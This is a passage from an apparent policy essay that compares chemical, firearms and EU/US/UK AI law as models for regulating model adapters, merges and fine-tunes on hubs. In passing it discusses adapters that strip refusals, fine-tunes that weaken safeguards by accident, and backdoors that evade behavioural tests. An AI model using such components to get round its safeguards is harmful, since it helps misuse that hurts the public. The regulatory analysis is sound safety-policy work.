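A lineage entry would name one model and cover everything made from it, including fine-tunes, merges and perhaps adapters designed to work with it. This resembles listing a chemical with its derivatives. The entry would cover compressed copies that a hash would not match, and many versions that do not exist yet.

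When regulators list a family of chemicals, they choose derivatives that drug makers can easily turn back into the listed substance, so each one offers a way to get it. But a descendant of an uncensored model may have lost the dangerous trait if someone has retrained it to refuse harmful requests or merged it with a safer model. Its ancestry makes it suspect but doesn't prove that it is dangerous.

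The number of harmless files on such a list would depend mostly on which ancestor the operator chose. An obscure fine-tune might have a handful of descendants. A popular base model such as Mistral-7B-v0.1 has descendants of many kinds, and an entry for the whole family would treat a maths tutor the same as a model made for fraud. An operator could set limits, much as chemists limit the number of carbon atoms. The entry might cover only direct descendants, or only merges in which the listed model supplied more than a certain share of the weights. Either limit would be somewhat arbitrary, because a small contribution can sometimes have a large effect.

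The entry would miss any model whose page did not name its parent, and Horwitz and colleagues found that most pages do not. A maker could also train the same harmful skill into a base model unrelated to the listed one. Lineage is therefore a better basis for choosing which files to test than for removing them.

### Listing files by declared purpose or training data

An operator could instead list components by what their makers say about them. An entry might cover any adapter described on its page as removing refusals, or any model trained on a particular dataset. The operator could start with the malicious datasets that 10a Labs found, and could add models openly advertised as uncensored before anyone had tested them.

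A bland description is enough to escape a listing by function. Smugglers similarly often ship designer precursors under the name of another product. Honest makers may escape the listing too, because an adapter listed under an actress's name need not mention deepfakes. Entries for training data are weaker still, because changing a few examples creates a different dataset, and the operator has nothing to compare if the maker keeps the data private.

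Harmless files would appear on the list whenever good and bad uses share the same words or data. A program that detects malicious code may have been trained on the same examples as one that writes it. A novelist and a fraudster may both want a model that refuses less often. 10a Labs could class only a minority of the applications it examined as malicious, so listing files by the word "uncensored" alone would probably affect many people with lawful purposes.

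These entries would also miss most accidental harm. In the experiments described earlier, the maths problems and medical questions that weakened refusals had no suspicious purpose, and nobody would list them as dangerous data. Declared purpose is most useful as evidence of the maker's intent, which may matter when a hub decides whether to suspend an account.

### Listing files by measured behaviour

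The last method ignores where a file came from and lists it for what it does. Suppose s(b) is the share of harmful requests that base model b answers, and s(b + a) is the share it answers with adapter a loaded. The operator could list the adapter for that base model whenever

s(b + a) − s(b) > t

where t is a threshold that the operator sets in advance. This comes closest to regulating a component for what it can become. It does not matter whether the file is new, renamed or compressed, or whether its maker disclosed anything.

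The same component can pass with one base model and fail with another. Ma and colleagues' tests of merged models show this if the threshold is a rise of ten percentage points in the share of harmful replies. With Qwen, the uncensored fine-tune raised the share by as much as 41 points, from 20% to 61%, while the maths adapter's effect stayed below the threshold. With Mistral, both components raised the share from 48% to between 51% and 65%, an increase of 3 to 17 points, so either could pass or fail depending on how the maker had merged it. A useful entry would have to name the base model and the strength of the merge as well as the component.

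The operator could instead set an absolute limit and list any combination that answers more than, say, 40% of harmful requests. That would be simpler, but Mistral exceeds 40% with nothing attached, so a combination could be listed because of a fault in the base model rather than the adapter. A limit on the increase would avoid this problem but would miss poorly protected base models.

A component escapes a behavioural list if its harmful effect falls just below the threshold or appears only in situations that the test does not include, as with a hidden backdoor that responds to a rare cue. The list would also include some harmless files made by people who did not know that their training had weakened a safeguard. An adapter for doctors or security professionals might also be listed because it answers questions that a general-purpose model should refuse. Testing takes far more work than comparing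 hashes, so an operator would probably use both methods. It could test a component once, list it if it failed, and then use hashes to find exact copies.

### Base models and the strictest category

None of the four methods determines how strictly the hub should treat each file. Copying the chemical categories would put the heaviest duties on base models, even though many people use them lawfully.

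Listing a public base model would also come too late, because anyone who has downloaded it can keep using their copy. A strict listing would mostly affect newcomers, including the students and small companies least likely to have saved a copy.

The different treatments of acetic anhydride show that an input's category need not depend on its importance to the product. The pending EU regulation separates the two more clearly. It would ban designer precursors but keep core chemicals that industry needs available under licence. A hub could do the same by removing only components with no lawful purpose, such as adapters made for non-consensual sexual deepfakes, and placing base models in a lighter category however essential they are. Adapters that remove refusals would fall in between, since some of their users have lawful reasons for wanting them.

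This arrangement would leave a serious gap for base models that developers release without safeguards. A regulator could test future models before release, when a strict category would still have some effect, but could do little about models already public.

If developers manage to filter dangerous knowledge out of base models, a hub could put adapters that restore it in its strictest category. But some biologists would have lawful uses for an adapter that taught a model virology, so the hub would still need a category short of removal for it.

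## Legal tests that judge a part by the finished product

Some items will only partly match a list, however carefully regulators write it. Someone can dilute a listed chemical, sell a pistol with a few holes left to drill, or average a banned model with a harmless one. Lawmakers handle these cases by comparing the item with the product someone could make from it. Depending on the law, the test is how easily a person could finish the product, how much of the product the item supplies, what the maker designed the item for, or what the holder intends to do with it.

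### Diluted and divided chemicals

EU drug-precursor law sets no percentage for mixtures. Under the European Commission's wording, a mixture counts as a listed substance if the substance in it can be "easily used or extracted by readily applicable or economically viable means". A weak solution may therefore count when a stronger product does not, if the chemical is harder to extract from the stronger product. The rule is flexible, but a customs officer cannot apply it by reading a label, because someone has to judge how difficult and expensive extraction would be. Even an expensive extraction becomes worthwhile if the drug sells for enough.

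The Chemical Weapons Convention uses percentages only to decide what companies must declare. They need not declare mixtures containing 30% or less of a Schedule 3 chemical or a Schedule 2 precursor. For the toxic chemicals in Schedule 2, the limit is 1%, or 10% if the plant handles only small amounts.

A mixture below these limits can still be a chemical weapon, because the Convention defines weapons by purpose. Its definition covers all toxic chemicals and their precursors "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", as long as the types and quantities fit those purposes. A chemical does not have to be on any schedule, so a newly invented one is covered from the start. The drawback is that inspectors have to infer intent, often from a type or quantity of chemical that makes no sense for the stated use.

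The Convention also covers binary weapons, which keep two or more chemicals apart until use, when they react to form a more toxic one. Its definition of a precursor includes a binary system's "key component", the chemical that "plays the most important role in determining the toxic properties of the final product" and reacts rapidly with the others. This rule is the closest parallel in chemical law to regulating AI files that do harm only when combined.

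Percentage tests are ambiguous for model weights because an adapter's share of a model can be measured in more than one way. The rank-16 correction described earlier contains 0.8% as many numbers as the matrix it changes, which would put it below even the Convention's 1% limit. Yet adding the correction to the matrix changes nearly all of the matrix's 16.8 million numbers, and by that measure the adapter's share is close to 100%.

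The EU's extraction test works better for some merges than for others. If someone blends a harmful adapter at a tenth of its strength into a public base model, anyone can still recover the adapter by comparing the result with the base model. For a blend of unknown components, only the "easily used" half of the rule is likely to help.

The key-component test assumes that one part matters most. In the earlier numerical example, much of the combined effect came from the interaction between two equal adapters, so neither is the key component.

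### Gun parts kits

American gun law has produced the fullest recent argument about when a set of parts counts as the finished product. The Gun Control Act of 1968 requires firearms dealers to hold licences, keep sales records and check buyers' backgrounds. It defines a firearm as a weapon that will fire, or is "designed to or may readily be converted to expel a projectile" by an explosive. Companies later began selling kits that buyers could assemble at home, and some of these companies argued that a kit was not a firearm. Police submitted about 1,600 untraceable "ghost guns" to the federal government for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021.

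The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) issued a rule in 2022 that covered gun kits. The ATF considers several factors to decide whether a buyer can "readily" turn a kit into a working gun, including how long and how difficult the work is, what expertise and equipment it takes, and whether the other necessary parts are available. Manufacturers and hobbyists challenged the rule before it took effect. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld it 7–2 in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025).

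Justice Gorsuch's opinion focused on one product, Polymer80's "Buy Build Shoot" kit. In an ATF test, a person who had never seen the kit made a pistol from it in 21 minutes, using common tools and instructions from YouTube. The Act explicitly counts starter guns as weapons, although they normally fire blanks and an untrained person needs up to an hour to convert one to fire bullets. The kit took no more work than that, so it also qualified as a weapon.

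Besides being easy to convert, the item had to be a "weapon" before anyone finished it, which excludes tools and toys even if they fire something. Gorsuch reasoned that people call an unfinished man-made object by the finished object's name when its intended function is obvious, as when someone calls an unassembled IKEA kit a table. The gun kit's name left little doubt about its function.

The challengers' best argument was that Congress had explicitly regulated parts elsewhere. The legal definition of a silencer includes "any part" meant for making one, and the definition of a destructive device includes a "combination of parts" from which someone can readily assemble one. The definition of a firearm has no such words. The majority agreed that the firearm definition was therefore narrower, and ATF accepted that the definition did not let it regulate separate triggers or barrels. But a narrower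 definition could still include a nearly complete kit.

The Act treats one part, the frame or receiver that houses the firing mechanism, as a firearm even when sold separately. The Court held that this can include an unfinished frame that needs only minutes of work. ATF's rule does not cover raw materials, such as an unmachined casting.

The ruling did not settle how far the law reaches. The challengers had argued that the law could never cover kits, so the Court only had to find one kit that it did cover. Gorsuch compared the harder cases to removing grains from a heap of sand until it is no longer a heap. The frame-or-receiver rule may also change. In May 2026, ATF's *New Era of Reform Questions and Answers* listed it as still under legal review, with no proposal to amend it.

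Other components attach to a base model as gun parts attach to a frame, but a frame is only useful for making a gun. People can make many different things from a base model, so in that respect it is closer to the raw casting. Ease of conversion is also a much less useful test for software. Some gun kits take half an hour to finish and others take a long time and specialist equipment, whereas a user can load almost any compatible adapter in minutes. If the only test were whether someone could readily convert a model into a harmful one, nearly every open-weight model would meet it.

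The rules so far sort as follows.

| Rule | Decisive words | What decides the case |
|---|---|---|
| EU drug-precursor mixtures | "easily used or extracted" | Ease of conversion |
| Chemical weapons declarations | 30% or less, or 1% for the most toxic | Share of the whole |
| Binary chemical weapons | "most important role" | Share of the effect |
| US firearms | "designed to or may readily be converted" | Design or ease of conversion |
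| Definition of a chemical weapon | "except where intended" for permitted purposes | Intent |

### The EU's one-third rule for modified models

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that developed it. The Act does not specify when someone who modifies the model becomes a provider too, but its preamble limits a modifier's duties to the modification. Bertuzzi (2024), in *How the EU's rules on AI models will ripple down*, took this to mean that anyone who altered a model would have some duties.

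The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) adopt a much narrower reading. Someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. The Commission treats a change as likely to be this significant if it takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

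The guidelines include an approximate formula for the computation needed to train a language model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of weights (also called parameters) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

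A third of that is 2.4 × 10²³. Now suppose someone fine-tunes the model on 10 million tokens, which is plenty for teaching it a new style or removing its refusals:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10⁶) = 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations

The fine-tune falls short of the threshold by a factor of 500,000. The model's size appears in both calculations and cancels out, so the rule in effect compares amounts of training data. The modifier would have to train on about 5 trillion tokens to become a provider. An adapter falls even further short, because training one skips part of the calculation for the base model's frozen weights and takes roughly two-thirds as much computation as full fine-tuning.

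If modifiers cannot find out or estimate how much computation the original model took, the Commission gives them a fixed threshold of a third of 10²³ operations for most models, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original poses systemic risk. The lower threshold is about 70,000 times the computation this fine-tune needs. An earlier draft would have set the threshold at about 3 × 10²¹ operations, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General-Purpose AI Guidelines*. The fine-tune would have fallen below that by a factor of about 6,000.

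The European Commission intended the criterion to exclude most modifiers. It acknowledges that few modifications currently meet it, and the *General FAQ* describes those that do as exceptional. The Commission set the threshold on the reasoning that anyone who uses so much computation has probably changed the model significantly. That is sensible, but changes that take little computation, such as removing refusals, can matter too. Because the one-third figure is only indicative, the Commission could in principle argue that a smaller modification had significantly changed a model's systemic risk, though this would fit poorly with its assurances to small developers.

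Merges are harder to classify. They involve no training, so making one takes almost no computation. But when providers estimate whether a merged model reaches the 10²⁵ operations at which EU law presumes systemic risk, the guidelines require them to count the training of the models that went into it. If the one-third test worked the same way, averaging two unrelated models that each took the same computation to train would exceed the threshold, since the second model's training would equal 100% of the first's. A hobbyist could then become a provider after a few minutes' work. If the test counts only the hobbyist's own computation, no merge will ever meet it.

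The main legal change in 2026 was in enforcement. Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models (Mayer Brown, *EU AI Act News*, 2026). The one-third figure comes from the guidelines rather than the Act, so the Commission can revise it without new legislation, and has said it may do so as the technology develops.

A model hub does not become a provider by hosting someone else's model. In the Commission's example, a developer who uploads a model to another organisation's repository is the provider. A modifier who crossed the threshold would have duties only for the modification. If they released the result under a free and open-source licence, and it posed no systemic risk, they would mainly need a copyright policy and a public summary of the data they had used.

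### California's derivative clause and the frontier laws

California's legislature took a broader approach in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. It applied to the largest AI models, called "covered models", which took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required their developers to take reasonable care to prevent the models and their derivatives from causing mass casualties or comparable damage.

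Under SB 1047, a "covered model derivative" included an unmodified copy, a copy with limited fine-tuning, and a copy "combined with other software". If the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million, the result became a new covered model and whoever made it became its developer. Below that level, the original developer had to anticipate what others might do. The one-third rule leaves small modifications without a new provider, whereas SB 1047 gave the original developer some responsibility for them.

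The words "combined with other software" would plainly have covered a model with an adapter loaded, but not the adapter file itself, which isn't a copy of the model. A hub would therefore have had no reason under the clause to treat the adapter differently. The clause could also have made a developer responsible for harm that came almost entirely from someone else's code, so the bill excluded harm from a combination if the covered model had not materially contributed to the other software's ability to cause it. This resembles the key-component test, but it doesn't require anyone to pick the most important part, because several parts can each make a material contribution.

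The bill would not have covered most of the models that people modify at home. Training the 8-billion-parameter model in the worked example took about 1/140 of the computation set by the 10²⁶ threshold.

The frontier laws that states have passed since then are narrower in this respect. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, also sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and counts any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer, so a company cannot stay below the threshold by dividing training into stages. The wording is less clear about someone who fine-tunes another company's frontier model, because the count includes the original training run. On a broad reading, even a small fine-tune of such a model would produce another frontier model. However, the heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

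New York's RAISE Act and the law Illinois adopted in July 2026 also target large frontier developers. None of the three laws would cover a hobbyist's adapter for a small public model, whatever the adapter did.

### Bans on abusive image generators

The UK has written an offence that can apply directly to a component. Under section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, it will be a crime to "make or adapt a thing for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of" child sexual abuse images. Possessing, supplying or offering to supply such a thing will also be a crime, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. A "thing" includes programs, services and information in electronic form.

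An adapter is information in electronic form, and it can facilitate the creation of an image even though it does nothing until someone loads it with a base model. Prosecutors would not have to show that the accused also possessed the base model. The offence depends on whether someone made or adapted the file for the prohibited use, not on its size, the computation used to train it or its share of the finished model. A general image model would not normally meet this test just because a user could misuse it.

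A person accused of possessing or supplying a generator has a defence if they prove that they did not know, and had no reason to suspect, what it was. A hub that stores a user's file commits no offence if it does not know what the file is and removes it promptly after finding out. Other defences cover work to prevent or investigate crime, the security services, and Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator.

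The Act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, but the government's legislation website still marks section 72 as prospective, meaning that it is not yet in force and nobody can be prosecuted under it.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act to ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Providers may not put a system on the EU market if they intend it to produce such material, or if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks adequate safeguards. They had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

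According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the foreseeability test applies only if a user can obtain the output "without requiring significant technical modification". Much will depend on whether loading an adapter counts as a significant modification. It may take the user only a couple of clicks, which suggests that it doesn't. But it also changes the model's weights, which looks like a technical modification in the literal sense.

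If loading an adapter counts as a minor change, the provider of an open image model may have to guard against adapters that strangers are likely to make. If the change counts as significant, the provider does not have that duty, and the question is whether the ban covers whoever made the adapter. It may not, because it applies to "AI systems" and an adapter does not work by itself. A hobbyist also has a reasonable argument for being outside the rule, because EU law defines supply to the market as part of a commercial activity. Giving the file away does not settle the matter, since a business can do that too.

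The preamble allows for the differences between open and closed releases by making a system's "release and distribution strategy" relevant to what a provider should do after people get around its safeguards. A company running an image generator on its own website can block requests and close accounts, which the publisher of a downloaded model cannot do.

### Three adapters under the same tests

Suppose three people publish adapters for the 8-billion-parameter model. The first adapter removes the model's refusals. The second is trained on medical questions and meant for doctors, but may weaken refusals by accident. The third teaches the model chemistry that its developer had filtered out of the training data.

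| Test | Refusal-removing adapter | Medical adapter | Chemistry adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of conversion | Covered | Covered if it weakens refusals | Covered if it supplies a dangerous skill |
| Share of training computation | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Most important role | Disputed | Probably not covered | Covered if the base model lacks the skill |
| Maker's design | Covered if removing refusals counts as a harmful purpose | Not covered | Depends on what it teaches |
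| Holder's intent | Depends on the user | Not covered in ordinary medical use | Depends on the user |

All three adapters are equally easy to load, so ease of conversion cannot distinguish them. The outcome depends on how the law defines the finished product. Defining it as "a model that answers harmful requests" would be too broad, because Mistral-7B answered nearly half of such requests with no adapter attached in the merging tests by Ma and colleagues.

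The share test clears all three adapters without anyone looking at what they do. That makes its answer the least useful, but it is also the clearest, since makers can work out in advance that they have no duties.

When each adapter is judged by its role, the refusal-removing adapter is the harder case. It stops the model from refusing, while the base model supplies the knowledge. A harmful answer needs both, so a regulator could reasonably call either one the key component. The chemistry adapter is simpler. If the base model cannot do the work without it, the adapter determines what is dangerous about the combination, much as the key component does in a binary weapon.

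A design test suits criminal law because it depends on what the maker intended. It would clear the medical adapter, whose maker may not know that it weakens refusals. That is fair to the maker but does not protect the next person who loads the file. A hub could reasonably use both kinds of test, suspending accounts on evidence of design and attaching warnings on evidence of effect.

A design test depends heavily on the purpose that lawmakers name. The maker of the refusal-removing adapter plainly meant to remove refusals, but not necessarily to help anyone commit a crime. The UK offence avoids this difficulty because the product it names has almost no lawful use. A law against "uncensored" models would have to cover lawful users too, or require proof of a further purpose.

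Intent would distinguish a university chemist from a weapon maker, but both would download the same file. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors compare the types and quantities of chemicals with their stated purpose. Quantity doesn't help with a file that people can reuse indefinitely, but type still does. An adapter that covers a broad chemistry syllabus is consistent with ordinary study, while one trained only on toxic agents would need a much more specific explanation.

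## Licences, thresholds and customer checks

For the chemicals most important to illegal drug makers, the EU requires buyers to show a lawful purpose before the sale and sellers to check it. These duties become lighter as the risk falls, and they almost disappear for a bulk solvent sold inside the EU.

### A sale of BMK and a sale of acetone

Suppose a perfume company wants to buy BMK, the amphetamine precursor that manufacturers also use in fragrances. BMK is in Category 1, the strictest, so the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 273/2004* (2004) requires both the supplier and the perfume company to have a licence from their national authority before they may possess it. More detailed rules that the European Union (2015) adopted later require an applicant to describe its planned operations and provide a certificate of good conduct, or an equivalent document, for the company and its responsible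 officer. The officer is a named person who has the job of making sure the company trades lawfully and the power to take the necessary decisions.

The authority considers the applicant's competence and integrity, and must refuse a licence if it has reasonable grounds to doubt the applicant's reliability. The licence lists the substances and operations it covers. The authority can require holders to renew the licence, or prove that they still qualify, at least every three years.

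The supplier may sell the BMK only to a licence holder that has signed a customer declaration, so the perfume company signs one on headed notepaper, stating exactly what it will use the BMK for. The supplier then stamps and dates a copy, which travels with the goods so that officials can inspect it on the road. The supplier must also secure its premises against theft. Businesses that only use Category 1 chemicals do not have the same duties to secure their premises and report thefts, which the European Commission has identified as a gap. If the supplier exports the BMK from the EU, it also needs an authorisation, which takes about five and a half hours of staff time on average.

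When a paint maker in the EU buys a few drums of acetone, which is in Category 3, from an EU supplier, neither company needs a licence, a registration, a responsible officer or a customer declaration. The supplier must still report suspicious orders, and it must register if its annual exports exceed a set amount.

Category 2 falls between these two sales. The table shows the main duties for trade inside the EU.

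| Duty | Category 1 | Category 2A | Category 2B | Category 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's permission | Licence | Registration | Registration | None |
| Business user's permission | Licence | Registration | None | None |
| Responsible officer | Supplier | Supplier | Supplier | None |
| Customer declaration | Every sale | Every sale, or yearly for regular customers | Every sale, or yearly for regular customers | None |
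| Exemption for small quantities | No | Yes | Yes | Not needed |

Yearly declarations reduce paperwork, but a supplier can accept them only for the less sensitive chemicals, and only from customers who have bought the substance at least three times in the past 12 months, in quantities that fit their usual consumption.

The EU definition of supply includes both giving a substance away and storing it in order to supply it. If a law for model files used the same definition, a hobbyist who shared a listed adapter for free would count as a supplier, and so would the hub that stored it.

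### What the checks cost

About 4,000 businesses held an active licence or registration to trade in drug precursors in the EU in 2023. The European Commission estimates that 92% of them are small or medium-sized. Licence fees range from €110 in Germany to €1,700 in Sweden. The wait can be a bigger problem than the fee, since a new or renewed licence can take up to three months. Belgium cut the wait from three months to two weeks by introducing a digital system.

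Customer declarations cost far more than licences because suppliers need so many of them. About 3,500 suppliers spend €22.5 million a year on declarations, or roughly €6,400 each, while renewing licences and registrations costs companies about €220,000 a year in total. In an earlier survey of 81 companies, 29 said the rules imposed unnecessary burdens and another 29 found the burdens acceptable.

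The declarations provide weak assurance because suppliers have little means of confirming what customers write. Companies told the Commission's consultants that the forms were inefficient, prone to errors and easy to falsify. The Commission wants to replace them with electronic checks that verify customers through digital identity systems. Cefic, the European chemical industry's trade association, also wants the whole process to be digital.

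The European Commission expects the change to save €17.6 million of the €22.5 million. But the companies it surveyed expected electronic checks to save only 36% to 40%, or about €8.4 million. Much of the difference probably comes from requiring fewer checks, since the option expected to save €17.6 million would drop customer verification for the chemicals now in Category 2. The Commission's internal review board asked for stronger evidence that the EU could remove requirements without weakening protection. The Commission replied by pointing to digitisation, which is a good answer for the checks that would move online but doesn't address the removal of the others.

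Even so, the controls seem to have made it harder to divert lawful supplies, since the Commission thinks the controls are why drug makers turned to designer precursors.

### Quantity thresholds in the United States

American law also varies its requirements by quantity. The Drug Enforcement Administration publishes a threshold for each listed chemical, with separate figures for domestic sales and for imports and exports. Transactions below the threshold are generally exempt from the record-keeping and reporting rules. In the November 2025 list, the threshold for acetone is 150 kilograms for domestic sales and 1,500 kilograms for imports and exports. The threshold for acetic anhydride is 1,023 kilograms for both, and the threshold for phenylacetic acid is 1 kilogram.

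Twenty of the 40 chemicals on List I have a threshold of zero, which means the rules apply to any amount. These chemicals include ephedrine, red phosphorus and the designer precursor APAAN.

Quantity thresholds make sense for solvents because a small amount of solvent can make only a small amount of a drug. Someone who wanted a large amount while staying below the limit would have to buy from many suppliers or wait. The EU's exemption for Category 2 counts a customer's purchases over a year, which makes it harder to split a large order into small ones.

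### How gated downloads work now

Hugging Face already has a basic customer check. According to Hugging Face's *Gated models*, an uploader can require users to request access before they download a model's files. This gating is off by default. When it is on, users must share their username and email address, and the system approves them automatically unless the uploader chooses to review each request. The uploader can also ask about a user's employer, country or intended use, download a list of everyone who has requested access, and block users whose internet addresses place them in the EU.

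A username and an email address don't prove who someone is. More importantly, Hugging Face lets the uploader decide who gets access. This helps uploaders who want to control their work, but it doesn't protect the public from the maker of a harmful adapter, who can approve every request or leave the gate off. A chemical supplier that checks a licence, by contrast, relies on a decision by a public authority that has looked into the buyer.

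Some companies use gating more strictly. According to Meta's *Getting the models*, the company reviews the information that users submit before giving them access to its Llama models, which can take a few days. On Meta's platform for outside researchers, those who want a model that is not on the approved list must explain how it relates to their approved research agenda, according to *Download machine learning models*. Meta can then compare the request with an agenda it has already examined, whereas with ordinary gating a company has only the user's own description.

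Users who are refused access to a gated model have few options. Hugging Face does not let them apply again, and the uploader may block anyone without notice. In *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*, a user called hallowheart publicly asked Meta to reconsider a rejection, citing a university affiliation and a robotics project. One post cannot show how often this happens. A compulsory system would need to give reasons for refusals and allow appeals, since access would no longer be a matter of the uploader's preferences.

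Civitai instead bans models of real people from its site. The ban covers a whole type of adapter, so Civitai does not have to decide which users may have one.

### A licence for a virology adapter

Licensing makes most sense for components that should be neither removed nor freely available, such as an adapter that restores virology knowledge filtered out of a base model.

**Verifying the uploader.** The biologist who made the adapter would prove their identity to the hub before publishing it. A university or company would also name a responsible person who could answer questions and withdraw the file. Ordinary uploaders would not have to do this. Verification would make it harder for a suspended uploader to return under a new name. It could matter most when a few people share many files, as with the accounts behind CivArchive's backup copies. But it would not reveal whether the adapter was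 dangerous, and an honest uploader can still publish something harmful by mistake.

The hub would make download gating compulsory instead of leaving the decision to the uploader. It could accept a licence from a public authority or check the applicant itself. Hugging Face currently approves individuals rather than organisations, so each member of a laboratory would need to apply. However, Hugging Face's *Gating Group Collections* explains that its paid service lets an organisation gate all the models in a collection behind one access request. A hub could similarly give licensed researchers access to a whole category of components.

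To get approval, an applicant would name a project, and a reviewer would check that it existed and needed the adapter. A regular user with a good record might receive approval for a year, much as regular chemical customers can sign a yearly declaration. Requiring a stated purpose would not stop a determined liar, but a false statement could help a hub justify suspending the user.

Reviewing each downloader's purpose would be feasible only for a small group of files. At one minute per request, reviewing Mistral-7B-v0.1's 19 million downloads would take about 317,000 hours. Many downloads come from automated systems fetching the same file again, but even if only one in a hundred came from a new person, the reviews would take more than 3,000 hours. This workload is another reason to leave popular base models out of the strictest category.

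Access checks on one site achieve little if another site offers the same adapter without them. A state could require anyone who distributes listed components to hold a licence, as each supplier of BMK must. The rule would have to cover people who receive the adapter and then share it, because any user can redistribute it for free. It should apply only to listed components, since licensing the distribution of all model files would burden university servers and small community sites for little benefit.

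The duty to secure premises is the hardest to apply to model files. A chemical supplier can notice a missing drum, but copying a file leaves the original in place. The hub can protect its own servers, but it cannot inspect the machines on which approved users keep complete copies. The gap the European Commission found in the rules for chemical users would therefore be much more serious for files.

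### What could replace kilograms

A hub cannot exempt small quantities of an adapter, because a single downloaded copy can be used without limit. It would need another way to decide which files require a customer check.

One possible threshold is the capability of the base model. Adapters for weak models would be exempt, while adapters for models that could help with a serious attack would need access controls. This could work for dangerous scientific skills, but it would miss most deepfake adapters, which work with ordinary image models that people run at home. The threshold would also have to change as developers found new ways to improve old models.

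Training computation is easier to measure, but it is a poor guide to what a small modification can do. Even the EU's one-third rule exempts almost every adapter. Williams and colleagues cite research on techniques for improving models after their main training, such as fine-tuning and giving them access to tools. Most of these techniques improved test scores more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

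Regulators could also impose duties once a file passed a set number of downloads. That would spare thousands of obscure hobby projects, but the first person to download a dangerous adapter might be the one who misuses it. People also upload renamed and compressed copies, which could keep each copy's count below the threshold even when nobody is trying to evade the rule. Download numbers are more useful for deciding which files to test first.

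The type of adapter is the most promising substitute. A hub could require a licence for any adapter that adds a listed skill, whatever its size or popularity, and none for adapters that add artistic styles or translation. But as with any listing by function, makers can misdescribe their adapters, and some types have both good and bad uses.

| Threshold | What it would exempt | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
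| Capability of the base model | Adapters for weaker models | Misses deepfake adapters |
| Training computation | Nearly all adapters | Small changes can have large effects |
| Number of downloads | Obscure files | One download is enough |
| Type of adapter | Ordinary skills and styles | Makers can misdescribe their files |

The closest precedent is in chemical regulation, where regulators had already set the threshold at zero for half of List I, so that the rules covered any quantity. A hub could likewise set a zero threshold for a short list of adapter types. It could also test what each adapter does, so that a harmless-sounding description would not exempt an adapter from the rule.

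### Duties for developers

These duties could also fall on parties other than hubs. Williams and colleagues compare three ways of dealing with downstream developers, their term for people who modify other companies' models. Upstream developers are the companies that build the original models.

Regulators could require downstream developers to, for example, test modified models for new dangerous capabilities and report incidents. This would reach the people who make the risky changes. However, these developers range from hobbyists to multinational companies, and many would struggle with rules designed for a large business. They may also know too little about the original model to find its risks. Williams and colleagues suggest limiting any duties to the developers most likely to raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

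Duties on upstream developers would fall on fewer and richer companies. A regulator could require them to build in safeguards and restrict certain modifications. But developers cannot foresee every change, and the regulator might have no way to intervene directly when their precautions failed. Developers might also forbid useful modifications to protect themselves.

The remaining option is to publish voluntary guidance or clarify who is liable under existing law when a modified model causes harm, without creating new duties. This costs the least and leaves hobbyists alone, but it may do too little about serious risks.

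Williams and colleagues recommend issuing guidance first, including modification risks in any rules for upstream developers, and adding targeted downstream duties only if needed. That order makes sense for models that companies run on their own servers. For open weights, it leaves a gap after release that a hub could help fill. Williams and colleagues also found few verified cases of a specific harm being traced to a modified model, partly because causation is hard to prove. Without better evidence, licensing everyone who fine-tunes a model would be hard to justify.

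In *Responsibility follows control* (2026), Dries Buytaert argues that each participant should answer for the decisions they control. Buytaert founded Drupal, a free program for building websites, and favours open weights. Under his proposal, model developers would be responsible for testing and release, and hubs for recording where files came from and checking that nobody had tampered with them. Companies that build products would be responsible for what the model can access and do, and users for deliberate misuse. He compares this to road safety, where manufacturers certify cars, drivers need licences, and in many states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone.

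Buytaert sensibly argues that a hub should not be responsible for everything that happens on a user's computer, because it cannot monitor what users do there. He also says that a hub controls its access restrictions, but he leaves these out of the duties he would give it. By his own principle, a hub that knows an adapter is dangerous should have some responsibility for whether anyone can download it.

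He would let governments block a model's release only if the release would make catastrophic harm much easier and blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. The second condition is also a good test for a compulsory gate, because gating an adapter that is freely available elsewhere inconveniences honest users and protects almost nobody.

### What a hub can do without a state

A hub could use its terms of service to require identity checks, gate listed components, limit access to approved purposes and close accounts. It is also better placed than a government to act quickly, because it controls each component's page and downloads.

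Vetting people is harder for a hub, which can ask for an identity document but cannot normally check criminal records or inspect a laboratory. Users may also not want to give a private company such information. Hugging Face hosts more than 2 million models, while the EU has about 4,000 licensed or registered chemical businesses, so Hugging Face could not examine every uploader as closely as chemical authorities examine a supplier. A public authority could instead license the relatively few people who need dangerous components. The hub would check the licence electronically, as the European Commission proposes for chemicals, without collecting the supporting documents.

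Only a state can bind every host in its territory, punish people for sharing a listed component, or authorise inspectors to enter business premises. A hub lacks these powers, so its strict rules may push files to a more permissive hub. This happened when Civitai banned models of real people, and Civitai could not have prevented it by improving its own checks.

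## Transaction records, suspicious-order reports and model lineage

A licence shows that an official once judged a buyer trustworthy, but not where the chemicals went afterwards. Authorities track the chemicals through companies' records and through messages that companies and governments send while a shipment is under way. A hub that licensed its users would need similar records and messages, along with a record of which files people had made from which others.

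### Following a shipment

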